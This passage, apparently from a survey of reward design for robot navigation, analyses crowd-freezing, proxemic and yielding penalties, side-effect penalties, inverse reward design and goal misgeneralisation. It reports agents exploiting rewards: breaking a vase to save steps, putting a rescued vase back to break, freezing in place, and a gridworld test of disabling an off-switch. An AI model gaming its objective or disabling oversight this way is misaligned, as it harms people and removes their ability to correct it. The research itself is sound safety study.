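| goes ahead | keeps straight on | 0.72 × 0.01 = 0.007 | 3% |
| goes ahead | steps aside | 0.18 × 1 = 0.18 | 63% |
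| waits | keeps straight on | 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 | 28% |
| waits | steps aside | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 | 7% |

A planner that predicts the person's movement separately from the robot's gives an 80% chance of collision if the robot goes ahead, so the robot waits. When the planner predicts both movements jointly, the robot goes ahead and the person steps aside.

In this example, the prediction that the person will make room depends partly on how assertive the designer has made the robot. The figure of 0.9 describes only the robot's tendency to go ahead, and if it were 0.5, the most probable combination would have the robot wait. The prediction may be wrong for someone who is looking at a phone or walks with a frame. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that people presumably don't behave exactly as the model predicts.

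The researchers tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs, each requiring a robot to cross 6 metres of crowded floor. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Any run stopped this way counted as unsafe.

The planner that predicted people separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. It often crept along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. The full cooperative planner, which also estimates which food counter each person is heading for, was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. A simpler version without those estimates was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. A fourth planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, was always safe but could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

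The figures of 63% and 19% overstate the benefit of cooperation, because the non-cooperative planner faced dense crowds more often. It made 58 of its 126 runs in the four densest bands that the researchers plotted, compared with 21 of 108 for the cooperative planner. The cooperative planner's results at each density imply that about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the non-cooperative one. Cooperation would then have halved the rate of unsafe runs rather than cut it by two thirds. This estimate is rough because it relies on few runs in dense crowds.

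The robot's appearance mattered too. Diners hardly noticed the first version, a low base with a laptop and a camera, and people can't make room for a robot they haven't seen. The researchers made it as large as a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. They measured safety and travel time but did not ask the diners how they felt about sharing the room with the robot.

Other researchers have tried to prevent freezing without relying on people to move. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks out the area where the robot could freeze or get in their way, and steers the robot around it. This reduced the rate of freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios.

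The problem still occurs in current planners. Van Der Meer and colleagues tested one that estimates the risk of collision from uncertain predictions. In scenes that included corridors and doorways, it stayed more than half a metre from everybody for 93.5% of the trajectory, the best figure among ten methods. But it ran out of time in 18.5% of episodes, because every path it considered carried a high risk as its uncertainty grew. In an open space, it ran out of time in 3.3% of episodes.

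Their own learned policy ran out of time in 4.0% of episodes in the first set of scenes. Trautman's argument might suggest that the robot would freeze, because the simulated people in training could not see it and never made room for it. The tests involved at most ten people, who, unlike those in training, could see the robot and avoid it, so the result does not show how the policy would perform in a packed cafeteria.

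### What a discomfort term penalises

A learning robot needs some reason to keep its distance, and the standard one is a small penalty for coming too close. Van Der Meer and colleagues subtract the following amount at every step on which the gap d between the robot and the nearest person is below 0.2 metres:

discomfort penalty = (0.2 − d) × 0.25/2

The 0.25 is the length of a step in seconds. They credit this basic reward to two influential papers on crowd navigation, by Yu Fan Chen and colleagues (2017) and Changan Chen and colleagues (2019). *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same penalty.

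At a gap of 0.1 metres, the penalty is 0.0125 per step, or 0.05 per second, so one second at that distance cancels a twentieth of the goal reward of 1. There is no penalty for passing at 0.21 metres.

Together with a step cost, these numbers determine how much time the robot must save to gain from crowding someone, much as the collision penalty does for hitting someone. If a designer adds a step cost of 0.01, which is 0.04 per second, the robot earns more reward by spending a second 0.1 metres from a person whenever this saves it more than 1.25 seconds.

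The formula leaves out several things that people probably care about. It counts only the nearest person, so squeezing between two people with 0.1 metres on each side brings no larger penalty than passing one person at that distance. The penalty also applies when somebody walks up to a robot that is standing still.

Speed has the opposite effect to the one a designer would want. The penalty accumulates over time, so a robot that passes at 1 metre per second loses half as much as one that passes at 0.5. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* tries to discourage fast passes by multiplying its own discomfort penalty by 1 + v/v₀, where v is the robot's speed and v₀ is its top speed. But the time spent near the person is proportional to 1/v, so the total for one pass is proportional to

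(1 + v/v₀)/v = 1/v + 1/v₀

The total penalty for a pass still falls as the speed v rises, and is a third lower at top speed than at half speed. It would rise with speed only if the penalty per second grew more than proportionally to speed.

The 0.2-metre limit is also shorter than the distance researchers use to judge the result. Van Der Meer and colleagues count a robot as respecting people's space when it stays more than 0.5 metres away. A robot between 0.2 and 0.5 metres from a person does badly on that measure but loses no reward.

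### Personal space

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall studied the distances people keep from one another and called the subject proxemics. He described intimate, personal, social and public zones around each person. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) turns these zones into a reward.

One reward design surrounds every simulated person with four overlapping bell curves, centred at distances of 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 metres, and gives the nearest curve the most weight. It adds up the curves of everyone in view, compresses the sum to a value below 1, and averages it over the area around the robot, giving nearby points more weight. The result, C, measures how much the robot intrudes on the people around it. The robot loses 15 times any increase in C and gains 15 times any decrease. It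 also gains 10 for reaching the goal and loses 10 for a collision.

Because the reward depends on the change in C, the robot loses reward when it enters a person's space and gets it back when it leaves. This is almost potential-based shaping but, like the usual progress reward, it doesn't cancel out completely. With the γ of 0.99 that Soualhi and colleagues use, the robot still incurs a penalty of 0.15 × C per step and another for being near people when the episode ends. The term is therefore closer to a hint for the learning program than to a measure of how much people's comfort matters.

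The proxemic term changed what the robots learned. Soualhi and colleagues added it to two existing navigation networks, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, and tested them among 15 simulated people. Each cell gives the result without any social term, then the result with the proxemic term.

| Scene and network | Success rate | Seconds to goal | Closest approach (m) | Time within 0.45 m of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
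| Circle, AttnGraph | 83%, 87% | 11.5, 12.0 | 0.48, 0.65 | 11.1%, 6.6% |
| Circle, MultiSoc | 88%, 89% | 10.7, 11.7 | 0.48, 0.58 | 12.5%, 9.2% |
| Corridor, AttnGraph | 72%, 74% | 13.4, 14.4 | 0.16, 0.67 | 10.9%, 5.5% |
| Corridor, MultiSoc | 60%, 80% | 12.4, 14.5 | 0.19, 0.71 | 10.1%, 8.2% |

The robots kept further away from people and took 4% to 17% longer. Success rose clearly in only one of the four cases. Even with the new term, the robots hit somebody in 10% to 23% of episodes. The two distance measures cover only successful episodes, so they can make a robot look considerate even if it hits a person in one run out of five.

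Soualhi and colleagues also tried two earlier social terms, one based on distance and one on how fast the robot closes in on a person. In the corridor, both lowered AttnGraph's success rate, from 72% to 67% and 59%, but raised MultiSoc's, from 60% to 66% and 77%. A term that helps one network may therefore hurt another.

Raising the weight on the proxemic term gave people more space, but too high a weight lowered the success rate because the robot avoided gaps it could have used. The shape of the zones also mattered. Planners often align zones with the direction a person is walking. When Soualhi and colleagues did the same, AttnGraph spent 11.7% of its time within 0.45 metres of people, compared with 6.6% for plain circles. They attribute the extra time near people to a less steady learning signal. Circles may be easier to learn from without better describing what people feel. The researchers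 leave a study of human preferences for later.

### Averaging over the people nearby

Tretter, Flögel and colleagues (2025), in *SINRL*, treat each person as a source of reward. At every step, each person within a set radius of the robot contributes

−0.058 × difference in speed − 1.1, if the robot is inside that person's personal space

−0.058 × difference in speed, otherwise

Personal space varies from person to person, between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. The robot can't observe it directly and has to infer it from how people keep their distance. The program then scales each contribution and averages the results. The goal reward and the collision penalty are both 4.

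Because the penalty is an average over the people nearby, a robot loses less reward for crowding someone in a group than someone alone. If the scaling factors are all 1, it loses 1.1 per step for intruding on the only person nearby, but 0.11 for intruding on one person in a group of ten. A plain sum would fix this, but the penalties would then grow with the size of the crowd and might keep the robot out of busy places altogether. The speed term also penalizes a robot simply for moving among people who are standing and talking.

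Tretter and colleagues compared their robot with SARL, the method from the 2019 paper. When they trained and tested both among people crossing a circle, their robot had 27 intrusions to SARL's 203 and a slightly higher success rate (99.3% to 98.4%). With random starts and goals, their robot had 40 intrusions to SARL's 72, but it succeeded less often (88.6% to 96.4%) and collided more often (4.5% to 0.2%).

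The reward accounts for only part of the gain, because the new robot also used a different kind of neural network. A conventional network with the same reward made 52 intrusions in the circle and succeeded in 86.1% of episodes. In one recorded episode, the SARL robot drove at close to top speed, reached the centre first and pushed the others off their paths, which made its own trip quick but slowed theirs.

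### Giving way

*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* rewards the robot directly for stopping when somebody is in its yield zone, a 90-degree sector that extends 1.5 metres ahead of it. The program calculates an urgency, u, which rises from 0 at the edge of the zone to 1 at the robot's centre. A robot moving at 0.1 metres per second or less gains 0.1 × u per step. A faster one loses 0.1 × u × v, where v is its speed.

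The same reward function distinguishes two kinds of collision with a person. A collision is active if the robot is moving and the person is in the yield zone, and the penalty is 50. Any other collision is passive, with a penalty of 3.5. The smaller penalty makes sense when someone walks into a stationary robot, but it also applies when a moving robot hits a person at its side, outside the 90-degree sector, even though its laser scanner covers all directions. The penalty for running out of time is 9, so the robot loses less by letting someone bump into it than by failing to finish.

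Rewarding a robot for stopping can also make freezing attractive. A robot that stands still in an empty room for all 500 steps of an episode loses 10 in step costs and 9 for running out of time. If it instead stands 0.75 metres from a person who doesn't move, the urgency is 0.5, so it gains 0.05 per step and loses 0.02 to the step cost. Without discounting, that adds up to 15 over the episode, or 6 after the penalty for running out of time. Driving to the goal is still better, since the best training runs averaged about 18 to 20 per episode, but freezing no longer gives a negative total.

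The best of the trained robots did not exploit this. It reached its goal in 95.1% of tests and ran out of time in 0.7%. It stopped on 32.4% of the steps when someone was in the yield zone. The dynamic window approach, an older planner that scores possible speeds, stopped on 64.5% of those steps but ran out of time in 20.1% of tests. The researchers therefore suspect that some of its apparent yielding was freezing.

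How much the yielding reward contributed is unclear, because the experiments did not include a version trained without it. The reward did not guarantee the behaviour. Two other learning programs with the same reward function stopped on only 14.8% and 5.2% of such steps. The original program stopped on only 2.9% when it was trained with people represented as simple discs instead of pairs of moving feet.

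### Keeping to one side

Nagahisa and colleagues wanted a robot to learn local conventions after its main training. They started with a policy that turns random noise into a driving command, so different noise may send the robot past a group on the left or right. They then kept this policy fixed and trained a second network to choose the noise. This way, the robot can learn which side to take while its commands still come from a policy that can already avoid people.

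One keep-left rule subtracts 0.25 at each step when the robot is not on the correct side of the pedestrians. Hitting a pedestrian also subtracts 0.25, but only once, and ends the episode. At four steps per second, a robot on the wrong side loses the equivalent of the goal reward every second. If it would need more than five steps on the wrong side to reach the goal, an immediate collision gives a higher return, ignoring discounting. The best policy avoids both penalties by keeping left, but this works only where there is room on the left.

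In simulation, the method trained the robot to follow a keep-left or keep-right rule, which the original policy did not follow, with little or no loss of success or speed. Nagahisa and colleagues then trained a real wheeled robot for 500 episodes among virtual pedestrians. In this test, a rival method that learns corrections to the original commands achieved a higher return, the measure used in training. But its success rate in reaching the destination dropped substantially under the keep-left rule, and its trips took longer under both rules.

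### The limits of adding terms

Each new term fixes an observed fault but adds a weight that the designers have to choose. The leg-sensing study set its weights through preliminary training runs, and Soualhi and colleagues chose their weight by varying it and comparing the results. The terms also interfere with one another. In the leg-sensing study, the designers had to switch off the reward for speed whenever a person was in the yield zone, because it would have worked against the reward for stopping.

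A weight that suits one place may be wrong in another. People accept a robot at arm's length in a lift but might not in an empty corridor, and a rule to keep left would cause trouble where everyone keeps right. Some conventions also depend on what happened earlier. Whether a robot is jumping a queue depends on who arrived first, and a Markov reward can't take that into account unless the state includes the order of arrival.

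Simulated people are another source of error. Soualhi and colleagues move their simulated pedestrians with ORCA, a rule under which everyone avoids collisions in the same way, and so do Nagahisa and colleagues. Trautman and colleagues tried to steer their cafeteria robot with an earlier rule of this type. With noisy tracking data, the robot failed to react even to a single person walking straight at it, and the researchers concluded that people do not choose their speeds as the rule assumes. Soualhi and colleagues expect their main results to hold under other simulation rules, and cite earlier work in support. If they do hold, the results don't depend on one model of pedestrians, but all of the models could still differ from real people.

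### Measuring whether people are comfortable

Francis and colleagues propose eight principles in their guidelines for evaluating social navigation. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025), a survey of the field, lists them. The table pairs each principle with the closest thing the studies above reward or measure.

| Principle | In plain words | Closest reward or measure |
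|---|---|---|
| Safety | the robot doesn't hurt anyone | collision penalty, collision rate |
| Comfort | people don't feel crowded or alarmed | discomfort and proxemic terms, distance kept |
| Legibility | people can tell what the robot will do | smoothness of motion, which is indirect |
| Politeness | the robot is considerate | yielding reward, share of steps stopped |
| Social competency | it follows local conventions | keep-left penalty, inspection of paths |
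| Agent understanding | it allows for what others intend | joint prediction, with no measure of its own |
| Proactivity | it helps to resolve a deadlock | time-out rate, which is indirect |
| Contextual appropriateness | it behaves as the situation requires | none |

Most of these measures describe the robot's movement, and researchers can be wrong when they infer people's reactions from it. The cafeteria team found that people struggle to interpret a robot that has stopped completely, because it could be switched off or waiting for them. Their cooperative robot turned on the spot while it looked for a way through. One diner noticed this and kept stepping in front of it, which the researchers called the robot dance. A measure that rewards stopping would score the motionless robot at least as highly as the turning one, although the turning robot was easier to understand.

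Kabir and Mysorewala compared more than 100 studies and concluded that the field has no standard social measures and pays too little attention to human-centred evaluation. The recent work on rewards has the same problems. Tretter and colleagues and Soualhi and colleagues tested only in simulation, and Nagahisa and colleagues combined a real robot with virtual people. The leg-sensing robot drove among five or six participants indoors, but the paper reports no success rate for those trials and no participant ratings. The evidence that a social term makes robots keep further away from people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people prefer the result.

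Delivery robots on pavements could provide some of the missing evidence, since they meet people who never agreed to take part in a test. A robot that waits at a dropped kerb for a gap in the traffic may keep well clear of everyone and still block a wheelchair user's only way off the road. None of the distance terms above would penalise this. Complaints and incident reports can show what people object to, but not what reward function a company used, or even whether it used one, because the same behaviour could come from a hand-written rule, a sensor fault or a remote operator.

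## Open environments and what the designer left out

A goal reward and a step cost cover only arrival and time, but people care about many other things in a home, in an office or on a pavement. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that a reward function which covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no value to everything else in it. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in its path.

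Suppose the direct route, through the vase, takes 10 steps and the route around it takes 16. With a goal reward of 1 and a step cost of 0.04, the returns are 0.60 and 0.36, so the robot gains 0.24 by breaking the vase. If the route around took only one extra step, the robot would still gain 0.04 by breaking it. A smaller step cost would shrink the gain, but the direct route would still have the higher return.

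A step cost or discounting gives the robot a reason to take the faster route, even though that route does damage. Without either, it would have no reason to prefer one route to the other.

A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. In this example, the penalty must exceed 0.24, or 1.20 if the detour takes 30 extra steps. But the robot could also short out a socket or scrape a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every such possibility. A driving reward can similarly omit passenger comfort. Amodei and colleagues expect unplanned changes to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings the way they want them.

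### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Once deployed, the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive through the lava if that is shorter.

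The proposed remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. Alice chose her reward because it led to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. Those maps had no lava, so a reward with a huge lava penalty would have led to the same behaviour. The robot therefore can't infer from the missing penalty whether she minds lava.

The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it works well by her true standards:

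P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the average true return, on the training map, of a robot that follows the written reward. β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and at a high β she almost always picks one that works as well as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

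P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last factor is how probable the candidate was before Alice wrote anything.

Suppose the training map has a 10-step route with 5 steps on grass and a 14-step route entirely on dirt. Alice's reward sends the robot along the dirt. Assume a step cost of 0.04 and leave out the goal reward. If Alice minds grass, with a true penalty of 0.2 for each step on it, the grass route is worth −1.40 and the dirt route −0.56. If she doesn't mind grass, they are worth −0.40 and −0.56. With β = 5 and one possible written reward for each route, she would choose the dirt route with probability 98.5% if she minds grass and 31% if she doesn't. A robot that started with even odds should now assign a 76% probability to her minding grass.

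Neither route touches lava, so the value of lava doesn't affect the calculation. If the robot initially treated −1, 0 and +1 as possible values for a step on lava, all three remain possible.

The robot also needs a rule for acting under this uncertainty. If those three values are equally likely, lava is worth 0 on average, and a robot that maximises its average return will drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample candidate rewards and choose the route whose worst total across the sample is highest. If a 10-step route crosses two cells of lava and a safe route takes 16 steps, the lava route's worst total is −2.40 and the safe route's is −0.64, so the robot takes the safe route.

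The worst case depends on what the designers give a value of zero. If they choose the starting place, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. In preliminary tests, giving zero to the average terrain from training worked better, so that an uncertain robot looks for a route like the ones it took in training.

The researchers tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In two simple versions, the robot's sensors reported the terrain type directly, and the robot reliably avoided lava when it used the method. One of these versions had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

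Two harder versions gave the robot 50 noisy measurements of each cell and no direct sign of lava. In one, the designer's reward was a linear formula fitted to those measurements, and the results resembled those of the simple versions. In the other, a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and both the literal robot and the cautious one did worse. The classifier had no label for lava, and it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

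The method can be cautious about a new hazard such as lava only if the hazard looks different from anything in training. If the robot's camera can't distinguish lava from dirt, the robot has no uncertainty to act on. *GIFT* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which rewards learned from people can assign arbitrary values to states outside the training data.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. For example, a robot trained on dirt and grass might refuse to cross a carpet. They expect that asking the designer will be the key to solving this. *InFeR* (2025) tests a related idea on a real four-legged robot. The robot should ask for help if its cameras go black or it reaches a dead end, but back away from a sudden obstacle by itself. In these cases the robot can't get through. Lava is harder to handle because nothing stops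 the robot from driving into it.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because evaluating one candidate requires solving a planning problem for each alternative Alice might have written. The researchers used approximations and tested them only on small maps with rewards that were weighted sums of measurements.

The method also assumes that the written reward is right for the training environment, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. If Alice's test room had a vase in it and her robot broke it without her noticing, the formula would treat her reward as evidence that she doesn't mind broken vases.

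### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually look for one reward that works in several training environments, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method that lets people write a different reward for each environment and then combines these rewards.

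The program combines the written rewards using the formula above. It multiplies the probabilities because each written reward is evidence about the same true reward. A map with grass and dirt shows how the designer weighs those two, and a map with gravel and dirt adds evidence about gravel. The robot then plans with the average of the resulting distribution, not its worst case.

Thirty people used sliders to set the weights for five maps of a grid with several terrain types. Another 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Across both tasks, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and reduced regret in new environments by 69.8%. Regret is the difference between the best possible true return and the return the robot gets.

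In further tests with grids, the method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types, the task was easy with or without the method, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

The researchers showed participants the correct route and asked for a reward that would produce it, so the participants did not have to decide what they wanted. The study therefore tests how well people can turn a known preference into numbers, not whether they would remember the vase. A terrain that appears on none of the maps remains as uncertain as lava was for Alice's robot.

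### Penalising side effects

Another approach is to penalise changes to the environment without listing them. The reward becomes

task reward − weight × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, such as the room before the robot arrived. If deviation is measured only by whether the robot can still return to the baseline, breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one, because breaking one already makes return impossible.

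Krakovna and colleagues show the problem with a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the robot pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the robot pushes the box sideways and can push it back later. But after pushing it back, the robot is on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the robot takes the shorter one.

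Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many possible states the robot has put out of reach:

deviation = average over all states s of max(reach from baseline to s − reach from current state to s, 0)

In the simplest version, "reach" is 1 if the robot can get to a state and 0 if it can't. With discounting, reach falls as the number of steps needed to get to the state rises. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so this push gets the higher penalty. In the experiments, this measure led the robot to take the safe route.

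In the vase example, half of all possible states have an intact vase. Breaking it puts that half out of reach, which gives a deviation of 0.5. Going round saves the vase but lowers the total reward by 0.24, so a penalty weight above 0.48 is enough to make going round the better choice, if the penalty applies once. The measure is less suitable for repeated damage. With ten vases, the first break rules out half of all states, the second a quarter, and the tenth only about a thousandth. The weight would have to be about 41 to stop the robot from breaking the tenth vase to save a single step.

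Attainable utility preservation replaces states with tasks. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the robot a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. The robot doesn't pursue them, but it estimates the return it could still get from each. The reward for an action is then

task reward − λ × (sum of |Q after the action − Q after doing nothing|) ÷ (sum of Q after doing nothing)

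Each Q is the best return available under one of the extra reward functions, and λ is the weight. Breaking a vase changes what the robot could achieve on many tasks that involve vases. The method aims to keep the robot able to pursue the true objective, which nobody has written down, so that designers can correct the reward later.

### The choice of baseline

Both penalties can cause new problems if the baseline is wrong. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the robot compares the world with its starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because that would change the starting state. The researchers call this interference.

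The robot can instead compare the world with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the start. This removes the reason to interfere but creates a problem called offsetting. In a second test, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

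Turner and colleagues use a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot then receives the penalty for the rescue only once and gains nothing by breaking the vase afterwards. To catch delayed damage, the robot simulates what would happen after the action and after doing nothing. The table shows which methods avoided each side effect in five gridworlds.

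| Method | Wedging a crate | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting the vase back | Stopping a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, doing nothing since the start | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, doing nothing since the start | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
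| Attainable utility, stepwise | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalises only the loss of options, and a robot that can't be switched off has more options. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains too, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this can also discourage useful changes.

The stepwise baseline works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so there is no added penalty for spilling coffee in it. A baseline of following the road would work better, but someone would have to specify it for each task.

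### Choosing the weight

If the weight λ is too low, the robot still breaks things, and if it is too high, the robot does nothing. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Ending the episode reduces every Q to zero, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and arriving is worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 with their usual λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the robot never goes to the goal.

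Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. Their results show that a good weight existed, but a real designer has no such measure to find it with. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the robot does its job.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The program earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells and nothing for leaving green ones alone. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the method caused 39% as many side effects as ordinary training and earned 111% as much reward. It did less well on other tasks, removing only a quarter of the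 side effects in one, and leaving 63% of them and earning less reward in another. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the program stopped moving.

A simple penalty for any difference from the starting state did better on side effects in those two weaker tasks, where little changed on its own. In the task with new cells, it usually earned no reward.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method still requires a way to recognise an undesirable outcome when it happens.

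### When the robot learns a different goal

The failures described so far come from a faulty reward function. A robot can also fail when its reward is correct, because it learned to pursue a different goal in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In a new environment, the robot keeps its skills but uses them to go to the wrong place. It then earns a low return even under the reward function used to train it, whereas a robot with a misspecified reward can do harm while earning a high return.

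Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained program generally ignored it and ran to the end.

In one maze, a simulated mouse trained with cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. In another, a program was trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests. During training, following shape or colour would have earned the same reward.

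Changing R or c can't fix this. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner take the same route and receive the same rewards. Only a different training environment can separate them.

A success rate can suggest that a program has partly learned the right goal when it has not. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline program collected it in 55.50% because the coin often lay on the way. The trained program did not seek out the coin and ran straight past it.

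More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variation, and the mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

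*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few varied examples may not be enough to teach the intended goal. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible return. Training that gets within 1% of the best policy may therefore never correct this behavior. In two of the paper's three environments, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until the two goals could be distinguished in about 10% of levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

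Their remedy is to train more often on the levels where the program has the highest regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on those mazes more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of the original levels were informative. The most flexible method worked in all three environments even at 0.001%, provided that the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly.

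When that method had to estimate the best return from earlier attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment. It also can't find a situation that never occurs, unless it can create one by editing levels. The reward also has to be correct in the rare cases, because if the designer forgot to penalize lava, more training on maps with lava would only reinforce driving through it.

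### Robots in unfamiliar places

Real robots also tend to repeat what worked in training. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, tested small pavement robots over 125 kilometres in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. The robots learned by imitating human operators, not from a reward function, so the results concern only how well a learned goal carries over to new situations.

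Policies trained on 25 hours of driving from a single site tended to ignore the direction of the goal and repeat the route they had seen. This worked in Kenya, where the route never crossed itself. In Wuhan, the robot passed the same central spot several times with different goals, and it often set off the wrong way.

A policy trained on 3,600 hours of data from 153 other places, with none from the test sites, needed 0.86 interventions per 100 metres of progress, compared with 1.86 for the single-site policies. Adding more hours from the same places soon stopped helping, but doubling the number of places reduced failures by about 15%. If that trend continues, halving the failures would take about 19 times as many places.

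*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same behavior in simulated household robots that handle objects. The basic policy went for the right object in 41.6% of tests with new layouts, but in only 16.1% of tests with a familiar layout and a different requested object. Marking the correct object in the robot's camera image raised these rates to 60.3% and 38.0%, so failure to identify the correct object explained much of the problem, but not all of it.

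Some recent robots are much better at reaching a place. In *NavOL* (2026), a four-legged robot succeeded in 25 of 30 real trials in an office, a gym and a corridor, while an earlier method succeeded in 8 of 30. In *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (2025), a robot lined itself up with an object in 79% to 95% of tests in three unfamiliar places, depending on the place and the measure. Lighting mattered most, and even failed runs generally headed in the right direction.

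Testers can also look for harm directly. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes using a video-generating simulator to search for unsafe behaviour, some of which the researchers then reproduced on real robots. All the policies they tested also had low success rates with unfamiliar objects.

Success rates are a poor measure of side effects. Suomela and colleagues count a stretch of the route as failed if the robot gets stuck after a collision, leaves the route for good, or needs an operator to prevent harm to the robot or bystanders. Under these criteria, a robot can still pass a stretch if it knocks over a flowerpot and drives on.

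## Objectives that are ambiguous or do not fit one sum

Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Go to the kitchen and see if anyone needs help." A designer who turns this into a reward function can fail for three reasons. The instruction has several readings, and the designer may pick the wrong one. The people in the house may want different things from the robot. Even if everyone agrees on what it should do, there may be no Markov reward that expresses the task.

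### What the instruction leaves open

The speaker hasn't said whether the robot may look in from the doorway or has to ask each person, or what it should do if the kitchen is empty. A goal reward and a step cost fix the answers to all of these questions. Suppose the designer sets a reward of R = 1 for stopping within a metre of the middle of the kitchen, with a step cost of 0.01. Driving there takes 40 steps, for a return of 0.60. Continuing round the table to look at everyone takes another 25 steps and lowers the return to 0.35. Under this reward, the best policy is to stop as soon as the robot is inside the radius, even if someone is lying on the floor behind the table.

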